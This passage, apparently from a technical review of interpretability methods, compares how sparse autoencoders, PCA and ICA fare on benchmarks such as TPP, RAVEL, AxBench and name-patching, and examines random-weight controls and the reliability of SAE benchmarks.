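Suppose removing the latents for "dentist" lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 75% and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average. If the other professions give similar results, the score is 0.18. A low score can mean that the removal had little effect, or that it lowered every probe's accuracy equally.

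Liu and Han compared ICA with public SAEs but did not include PCA in this test. When they removed a small to medium number of coordinates, ICA did better than the SAEs in all three models. As they removed more, the SAEs did as well as ICA and sometimes better.

They attribute this to dictionary size. ICA may concentrate a concept in a few components, while a large SAE spreads it over many narrower latents. At larger budgets, ICA starts to run out of components specific to the concept. Removing 100 coordinates removes at least 2.2% of ICA's split coordinates in Gemma, but only 0.6% of the latents in a 16,384-latent SAE.

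ICA may also benefit from how the test handles reconstruction errors. An SAE divides each activation vector into a reconstruction and an error, $x=\hat x+e$. Karvonen and colleagues typically edit $\hat x$ and then add $e$ back, so that the SAE's general inaccuracy does not affect the result. But any information about dentists in $e$ remains after the edit, and the probe can still use it. A full-size ICA has no error term, so some of its advantage could come from having invertible coordinates, regardless of their directions. Running PCA in the same test would help check this, since PCA is also invertible.

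TPP also seems to favour dense coordinates, and ICA's coordinates are non-zero on almost every token. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs scored best on TPP with more than 400 active latents, while researchers usually choose between 20 and 200. They did not find this pattern in a closely related test, which removes gender from a probe that has confused it with profession.

TPP involves an intervention, but it measures the accuracy of probes that the researchers trained. It can use stored activations without running the rest of the model, so it takes little compute. A good score shows that the stored information about one concept can be separated from the rest, but the model might never use that information. Liu and Han treat TPP as one diagnostic among several because its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

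### Patching a name into the model

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues measured the model's own predictions on indirect object identification, in which a model completes a sentence like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is "Bob". They also ran the model on a target sentence that replaced "Bob" with another name, such as "Vanessa". They then tried to make the model treat the original sentence like the target by changing as few features as possible.

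For each token $i$, they computed the latents' activations $c_{i,j}$ on the original sentence and $\bar c_{i,j}$ on the target. They then edited the residual stream:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{j\in F}(\bar c_{i,j}-c_{i,j})\,d_j .$$

Here $F$ is the set of latents to patch, and $d_j$ is the direction of latent $j$. The formula moves only those latents to their values on the target sentence and leaves the rest of $x_i$ unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. Success was measured by the KL divergence between the edited model's predictions and those on the target sentence, which is zero when the two are identical.

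They adapted an algorithm called Automated Circuit Discovery to decide which latents to patch first. It measures how much each latent contributes to the change in the output, averaged over 50 sentences, and orders the latents so that each new patch usually reduces the divergence further. They ran it separately for each method, so PCA had its own best order.

In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAEs needed fewer patches and a smaller total edit than PCA to reach the same divergence. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty was also less effective than the SAEs, which suggests that sparsity matters and that training an autoencoder is not enough.

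Sparsity might reduce the number of patches needed to change a name. If "Bob" and "Vanessa" each have their own latent, changing one to the other takes two patches. Principal components follow the main directions of variation over all text, and the difference between two names is probably spread over many of them. If it were spread evenly over 100 components, each patch would correct only 1% of the squared distance.

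PCA would reach a lower divergence than the SAEs if the number of patches were unlimited. Patching all 1,024 components at every token reproduces the target sentence's activations exactly, so the divergence falls to zero. Patching every SAE latent still leaves the original sentence's reconstruction error in place of the target's, so some divergence remains. Cunningham and colleagues observed this, and found that more divergence remained for SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty because they reconstructed the activations less accurately.

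This is better evidence of faithfulness than any probe, because the edits changed what the model predicted. However, it covers only one simple task and leaves out ICA, which came closest to SAEs in the interpretability test. ICA might have needed fewer patches than PCA if some of its components responded to particular names.

### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

If an SAE fails to change a name, the fault could lie with the SAE or with the model, which might not represent names in a way that any simple edit could change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, separated these possibilities by building a dictionary from labels. They used the same task in GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified the attention heads responsible. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information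 between tokens.)

Each prompt has three attributes, which are the indirect object's name, the subject's name and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues approximate a head's output $a(p)$ on prompt $p$ as

$$a(p)\approx \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}} .$$

Each vector $u$ is the average output over prompts that share one value of an attribute, minus the average over all prompts. Changing the object from Bob to Vanessa means subtracting the vector for Bob and adding the one for Vanessa. The edit counts as successful if the model then makes the same prediction as it does when the activation from a real prompt with the new name is inserted instead.

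The supervised dictionary worked well, so a simple linear edit can control these attributes. If an SAE does much worse on the same edit, the SAE is probably the cause.

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations from the task itself. Substituting the SAEs' reconstructions preserved most of the model's preference for the right name, but their latents were much worse than the supervised vectors for making edits. SAEs trained on general web text did worse at both preserving the preference and making edits.

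Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary when an edit could remove one latent and add another. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Otherwise, an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could succeed without separating the attributes, because an edit could replace the entire activation.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The SAEs were trained only on sentences from the task, and the TopK SAEs had three active latents to match the three attributes. For ordinary text, we don't know how many latents should be active.

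The newer SAEs were most competitive when the researchers could choose the latents that best produced the desired activation, and less competitive when they had to choose those that best matched the name or its position. A latent that is easy to label is not always the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

### Changing one fact and keeping the others

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate several facts about the same thing. For example, one edit should make Llama 2 7B place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The researchers run the model on a sentence about Tokyo, copy the values of the "continent" coordinates into its activations for Paris, and ask about both continent and language. Because these values come from a real input, the edit is less likely than an arbitrary one to put the model in a state it would never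 reach by itself.

The Cause score is the share of edits that change the intended fact. The Iso score is the share of other facts that stay the same. The Disentangle score is the average of the two, so an edit that does nothing still scores 0.5, with a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1. Replacing Paris completely with Tokyo also scores about 0.5, with a Cause score near 1 and an Iso score near 0.

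Huang and colleagues fitted PCA to activations for one type of entity at a time, such as cities, so its components describe differences within that type. They trained a classifier with an L1 penalty to predict each attribute from the components, and kept those with large enough weights. They chose SAE latents the same way. They trained the SAEs, which had 16,384 latents, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. If each sentence supplied one activation vector, there were only about six vectors per latent, which is very little data for an SAE.

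The best method was multi-task distributed alignment search, which rotates the activation space and learns which part of it to swap. It trains on the results of these swaps, with separate goals for changing one attribute and preserving the others. PCA and the SAEs were not trained on those results, and their classifiers selected coordinates that predicted an attribute, whether or not the model used those coordinates. It is therefore unsurprising that the supervised method did best. Like Makelov and colleagues' dictionary, it shows what performance is possible.

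Karvonen and colleagues' version replaces the classifier with a mask, trained on the outcomes of 7,000 example edits, that selects which latents to swap. Success in this version therefore depends on supervision even for SAEs. The paper's supervised method, which also learns a rotation, scored 0.87. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best.

A perfect score may be impossible. If Paris were in Japan, it would also be in Asia, so a model that reasons consistently should change the continent along with the country. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be separable in the model. Makelov and colleagues object more broadly that the categories people use may not match the ones the model uses. A high score is therefore stronger evidence for a method than a low score is against it.

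### Steering the model with a direction

Steering tests whether adding a direction to the activations makes the model write about the corresponding concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering and for detecting concepts in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts per layer from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and 72 ordinary responses served as negative examples.

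Wu and colleagues used a language model to rate each steered output for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, with each rating from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text that ignores the instruction gets zero even if it is full of the concept. They chose each steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

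For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive on steering or detection, and did worse on both than the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones. The difference in means was also among the best methods for detection. A new supervised method, which learns one direction for both tasks, came closer to prompting and finetuning.

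The PCA baseline in *AxBench* differs from PCA as a general dictionary. Wu and colleagues took the activations from positive examples only, subtracted their mean and kept the top component. Suppose each activation vector is $h=a\,c+b$, where $c$ is the concept's direction, $a$ is its strength on that token, and $b$ is everything else. If $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(a)\,cc^\top+\mathrm{Cov}(b).$$

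If the concept has strength 5 on every token, $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is zero and PCA cannot detect it, although the difference in means is at its largest. If it has strength 5 on 10% of tokens, its variance is 2.25, and PCA finds it only if nothing else in the texts varies more. A poor result for this baseline would therefore be weak evidence that the full set of principal components lacks a useful direction. Wu and colleagues also tested linear artificial tomography, which applies PCA to differences between random pairs of examples. About half of those pairs combine a positive and a negative example, so this method can detect the shift that centring removes.

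The SAEs were also at a disadvantage when a latent's published description was wrong. Wu and colleagues used this description both to choose the latent and to generate the test texts, so they then tested the latent for a concept it did not represent. Wrong descriptions did not affect the supervised methods, which learned from the generated examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, confirm that the choice of latent matters. When they used labelled data to select and describe latents, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of extra weights. The SAE dictionaries evidently contained better steering directions than the original test had used. But this method requires labelled data, and anyone who has that can also compute a difference in means without training an SAE.

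Jørgensen and Hansen also found that low L0 may not be crucial for successful steering. ICA's dense coordinates may therefore not prevent it from steering well, but Liu and Han leave steering to future work.

Successful steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but this is weaker evidence of faithfulness than a successful patch. A large push can produce activations that no real text would, and the model may respond to them through computations it does not normally use. Still, steering would be an easy first test of whether ICA components affect a model's output, since Liu and Han's software already provides the writing directions. Liu and Han fitted ICA to activation vectors of length one, so an experimenter would have to scale each push to the length of the vector it changes.

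## Would random directions score as well?

An SAE might beat PCA on a benchmark because it has many more directions, sparser coordinates and a threshold for each latent, rather than because it has learned better directions. A dictionary with partly random weights would share these advantages. If that dictionary also beats PCA, the SAE's win is weak evidence about what the SAE has learned.

### Three partly random SAEs

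Alongside their experiments on planted features, Korznikov and colleagues ran this check on language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens of web text each time. The SAEs had 32 latents per dimension, which makes 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They also trained three controls on the same data:

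- The frozen-decoder SAE keeps random writing directions and learns only the encoder.
- The frozen-encoder SAE keeps random reading directions and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
- The soft-frozen SAE learns both, but after every training step the program pulls each decoder direction back to within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start.

The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160. Causal editing is the Disentangle score from *RAVEL*.

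| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o-mini tested interpretability by describing each of 200 latents and then judging which of 100 texts activate it. Half of the texts do, so guessing would score 0.5. In a single run, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 according to the paper's abstract, or 0.88 according to its main text.

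Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that random baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing and 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance. But the baseline figures come from two different controls. The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the rest come from the soft-frozen SAE. Neither control came close to the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen SAE was the better control overall, but when the probe used five latents, its advantage over guessing was about a third smaller than the trained SAE's.

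The frozen decoder's directions are also not completely random, because the researchers drew them from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. They therefore lean towards the directions of high variance. PCA uses the same covariance to find its components. When the directions were drawn evenly from the whole space instead, the probing score fell from 0.69 to 0.67 and explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

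### What the controls leave free to learn

Sparse probing and automated interpretability depend only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen-decoder SAE for Gemma learns an encoder with 170 million weights, so it can detect a concept well even if its decoder direction for that concept is meaningless. Its probing score of 0.69 shows that probing doesn't measure the quality of the decoder directions, but it doesn't show that random detectors probe as well as learned ones.

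The frozen encoder is the better control for that question, and trained SAEs clearly beat it. Its probing accuracy with one latent was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for trained SAEs. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, though that is still a lot for random reading directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that dictionary size inflates probing scores, because with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

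However, size alone has a limited effect. If activations varied equally in all 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the ideal direction for a concept. If the classes were also Gaussian and a full probe separated them with 94% accuracy, this direction would classify only 56% of examples correctly. The frozen encoder probably does better because real activations vary mostly within far fewer dimensions, which makes chance matches closer.

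The causal editing result depends entirely on the soft-frozen SAE. In layer 12, both architectures in the published tables (BatchTopK and JumpReLU) did significantly better when fully trained than with a frozen encoder or decoder. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, barely above the 0.5 for an edit that does nothing.

In the other two layers, the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52, close to the fully trained SAEs' 0.51 to 0.53. This is weak evidence that random directions edit as well as learned ones, because the edits hardly worked with either.

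### How much can a decoder learn within a cosine of 0.8?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen SAE cannot have learned the model's features. They calculate a chance below $10^{-315}$ that a given feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random starts. They conclude that the SAE must succeed through tiny adjustments to directions that stay essentially random.

The probability is right, but a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, which is a large adjustment. Let $r$ be a latent's random start. The limit allows any direction of the form

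$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v ,$$

where $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $r$. In 2,304 dimensions, $r$ is nearly perpendicular to any given feature $g$, so training can choose $v\approx g$. The latent then has a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. The closest of all the random starts has a cosine of only about 0.09.

Several latents can do better together. If four latents all learn the same $g$ and are active together, their random parts partly cancel, and the sum has a cosine with $g$ of

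$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36+0.64/4}}\approx 0.83 .$$

The paper also tests stricter limits, which show how much this freedom matters. The second column gives the highest cosine a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The last row gives results for a frozen decoder whose directions are drawn uniformly from the whole space, as they are for the soft-frozen SAEs.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with a feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
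|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The researchers emphasise that probing and editing scores fall only slightly as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But editing scores and explained variance fall much further when the decoder is completely frozen. Most of the soft-frozen SAE's success at editing therefore comes from the part of each direction that it learned.

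A direction with a cosine of 0.6 is still 53 degrees from the feature, yet a dictionary of such directions apparently scores about as well on causal editing as a fully trained one. A good score is therefore evidence that the directions contain something the model uses, but not that they are accurate.

The 0.8 limit has some basis in how SAEs train. An ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 82% of the variance after 10% of its training and 86% at the end. At the 10% point, its decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their initial values. An SAE evidently gains much of its reconstruction ability before its directions have moved very far.

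The results of the statistical tests are less dramatic than the headline comparison. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, a test can easily miss a real difference. For example, the 0.03 gap in probing between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is about 1.7 standard errors, so the trained SAE is probably better. The gap to the best control was larger in layer 19, at 0.05 for BatchTopK and 0.08 for JumpReLU.

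Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to these experiments. Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs might represent concepts through groups of latents, and answer that trained SAEs have only a small lead even when the probe uses five latents. In layer 12, however, the BatchTopK SAE's lead grew when the probe used five latents instead of one, from 0.03 to 0.05 over the frozen decoder and from 0.06 to 0.13 over the soft-frozen SAE, which gives the objection some support. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

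### SAEs on random transformers

Another control randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In one version they used each model's weights from before training. In two others they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the token embeddings. These randomised models contain no learned grammar, facts or concepts, except any in the trained embeddings.

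They trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension on these models and had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 latents from each SAE. They then gave Llama texts with some tokens marked and asked it to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens.

The interpretability scores for random models were often close to those for trained models, especially at the largest sizes. Explained variance was also fairly similar. Both measures were far higher than in a negative control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, where the interpretability score was near chance. More training data, up to a billion tokens, didn't change the pattern in the models where this was tested.

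Loss recovered is no use for this comparison, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE.

Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained models from random ones by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero when a latent responds to only one token. It increased with depth in trained models, but in random models it was usually lower and did not increase, because many latents responded to a single token.

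For example, a latent from an untrained Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "papers". Its top examples used the word for abrasive papers, a student's essay and a vehicle's documents. The explanation "responds to the word papers" predicts this latent very well, but the network has done nothing with the word's meaning. In trained models, some latents scored highly even though they responded to many different tokens. Random models had almost none of these latents.

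The paper offers two explanations for the high scores. One is that the text has sparse structure, which a random network preserves. If the input is a sparse sum $x=Gz$ and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $A$, the output is $AGz$, a sparse sum with the same coefficients along different directions. An SAE can find those directions even if the transformer has learned nothing.

The other explanation is that the network's architecture creates sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with one hidden layer and found that an SAE needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the output than to reconstruct the input. They found some support for both explanations and didn't decide between them.

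The second explanation probably can't account for the interpretability scores by itself. The negative control also passes its inputs through a transformer, but its latents are uninterpretable because a word gets a different vector each time it appears. A network could make activations sparser, but people can label the resulting latents only if the activations are still tied to particular words.

Other researchers were not very surprised. Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023, and found many latents for single tokens and others they could not interpret. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the single-token latents account for the similar scores, since they are the easiest kind to explain. The commenter also pointed to latents that track a token's position in the text, which they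 would not expect to find in a random transformer. Another commenter blamed the evaluation method and expected latents from random networks to look much worse on inspection.

These replies are mostly consistent with the paper's data on how latents spread over tokens, but the average interpretability score is still a poor measure of what a model has learned.

A wider set of tests separates trained from random models better. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on trained and randomly initialised versions of Pythia-1B, and those on the trained model generally scored significantly higher on every *SAEBench* measure except TPP. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because most of their tests are designed to compare SAEs on the same model. TPP in particular measures a fall in probe accuracy, and probes on the random model start with much lower accuracy.

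### How reliable are the benchmarks themselves?

A gap between an SAE and a control is informative only if repeated runs of the test produce similar scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the tests in *SAEBench*, which he helped develop. He first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column shows the smallest score difference between two SAEs, with one run each, that is clear at the 95% level.

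| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| *RAVEL* Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
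| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

To be told apart on TPP with 50 latents, two SAEs would need to differ by almost as much as the average score. Scores also change when the same SAE is retrained, not just when the test is rerun with a new seed. In the frozen-decoder experiments, the *RAVEL* score of a fully trained SAE had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between training seeds, far more than the 0.001 between test seeds here.

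Chanin then trained SAEs and tested them at many points along the way. TPP scores with 500 latents removed fell as training went on, and so did scores on spurious correlation removal (SCR), a related test that removes gender from a probe for profession. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse. SCR scores also fell for two of four SAEs at the test's standard setting of 10 latents.

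Most tests couldn't reliably rank similar SAEs either. When he compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three training runs each, only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference between versions clearly larger than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. The other three were *RAVEL* Disentangle and sparse probing on 113 datasets, with one latent and with five.

Finally, he built versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR for the planted features of *SynthSAEBench* and trained 35 SAEs on those features. He included three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one that had the correct answer for 4,096 features. For sparse probing on combinations of features, the rank correlation with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87. For TPP at the standard setting, it was −0.03. For SCR, it started at 0.65 but fell to −0.64 with 500 latents removed. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect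 SAE below 11 of the trained ones.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR. The case against them is strong because they failed in several independent ways. He considers sparse probing on the larger collection of datasets the most reliable test.

His sparse probing result seems to conflict with that of the frozen-decoder SAE, which probes well even though its writing directions are random. But the encoders and decoders of ordinary SAEs probably improve together, so a test of the encoder also predicts the quality of the decoder. Freezing the decoder breaks that link. One of his damaged SAEs has its decoder directions shuffled between latents, but this doesn't test the link, because shuffling changes neither the probe's inputs nor the MCC. So sparse probing may rank similar SAEs well but be a poor guide to the writing directions of a different method, such as ICA.

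### Which gaps for PCA and ICA hold up?

The word-embedding results are the most convincing. ICA, PCA and varimax differed there only in how they rotated the same whitened data, so neither dictionary size nor whitening can explain why ICA scored higher.

Cunningham and colleagues' interpretability test on Pythia-70M included random directions, and both SAEs and ICA scored higher than them in the early layers. But these random directions had no learned encoder or threshold, so they were a weaker control than a frozen SAE. The SAEs' lead over PCA and ICA could shrink against that stronger control, and a random transformer might also produce many equally interpretable latents.

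On sparse probing in Gemma's layer 12, the SAE with a frozen decoder also beats the raw coordinates, 0.69 to 0.65, so an SAE can beat them without learning its decoder directions. ICA beats PCA on the same test, but without a random rotation for comparison, we don't know how much of its lead comes from whitening.

ICA's lead over SAEs on TPP is the least secure. It appeared at the smaller budgets, where the test is noisiest, but noise alone probably can't explain a lead in all three models. The larger problem is that TPP, at its standard setting, barely tracks dictionary quality, so a consistent lead may have little to do with better directions.

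The patching experiment on Pythia-410M gives better support for SAEs over PCA, because it included a control without a sparsity penalty. But nobody has run a soft-frozen SAE on that task, so we can't tell how accurate the directions have to be.

### Matched controls for PCA and ICA

The simplest missing control is a random rotation of the whitened data. It keeps ICA's whitening matrix $K$ but replaces the learned rotation $W$ with a random rotation $Q$:

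$$s_Q = QK(x-\mu),\qquad D_Q=(QK)^\dagger .$$

The random rotation control has the same number of coordinates as ICA, all with the same variance, and it reconstructs the activations equally well when it uses all of them. Its writing directions $D_Q$ come from the pseudoinverse, as for ICA. If ICA beats PCA on sparse probing but only ties with this control, ICA's lead comes from whitening. Whitened principal components are also a rotation of the same data, and including them would show whether PCA loses because of its directions or their unequal scales.

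A comparison at equal sparsity also needs a control, because selecting the largest coordinates on each token helps any basis. In a random rotation of whitened Gaussian data, the largest 160 of 2,304 coordinates (7%) would hold about 35% of the squared length. The largest 160 ICA coordinates should hold more than that if ICA has found sparse structure. Cunningham and colleagues limited the number of active PCA and ICA directions in this way, and a fair test would apply the same limit to the random rotation.

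Splitting ICA's components by sign gives 4,608 non-negative coordinates in Gemma, so an SAE with 4,608 latents is the closest in size. Increasing the number of random directions from 2,304 signed directions to 73,728 latents raises the best match expected by chance with a given direction only from about 0.08 to 0.09. Dictionary size also affects tests like TPP, so experiments that remove coordinates should compare the effects of removing equal shares of each dictionary as well as equal numbers.

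A researcher could compare writing directions with nearly everything else matched by training four SAEs with 4,608 latents and the same L0. Three would have frozen decoders, one with both signs of ICA's writing directions, one with both signs of the principal components, and one with both signs of the random directions in $D_Q$. The fourth would learn its decoder. All four would learn their encoders and thresholds, so differences between them would come almost entirely from the writing directions. The researcher could test them with *RAVEL* and patching, since sparse probing can't detect bad writing directions.

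ICA also needs a control with a random transformer. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix doesn't change ICA's components, because whitening removes the effect of the matrix up to a rotation. A random linear layer would therefore preserve every component that ICA could find in the token embeddings, so many of the word-specific components in Liu and Han's audit might also appear in a random GPT-2. Components that depend on several earlier tokens are less likely to appear there, so those would be the first to compare.
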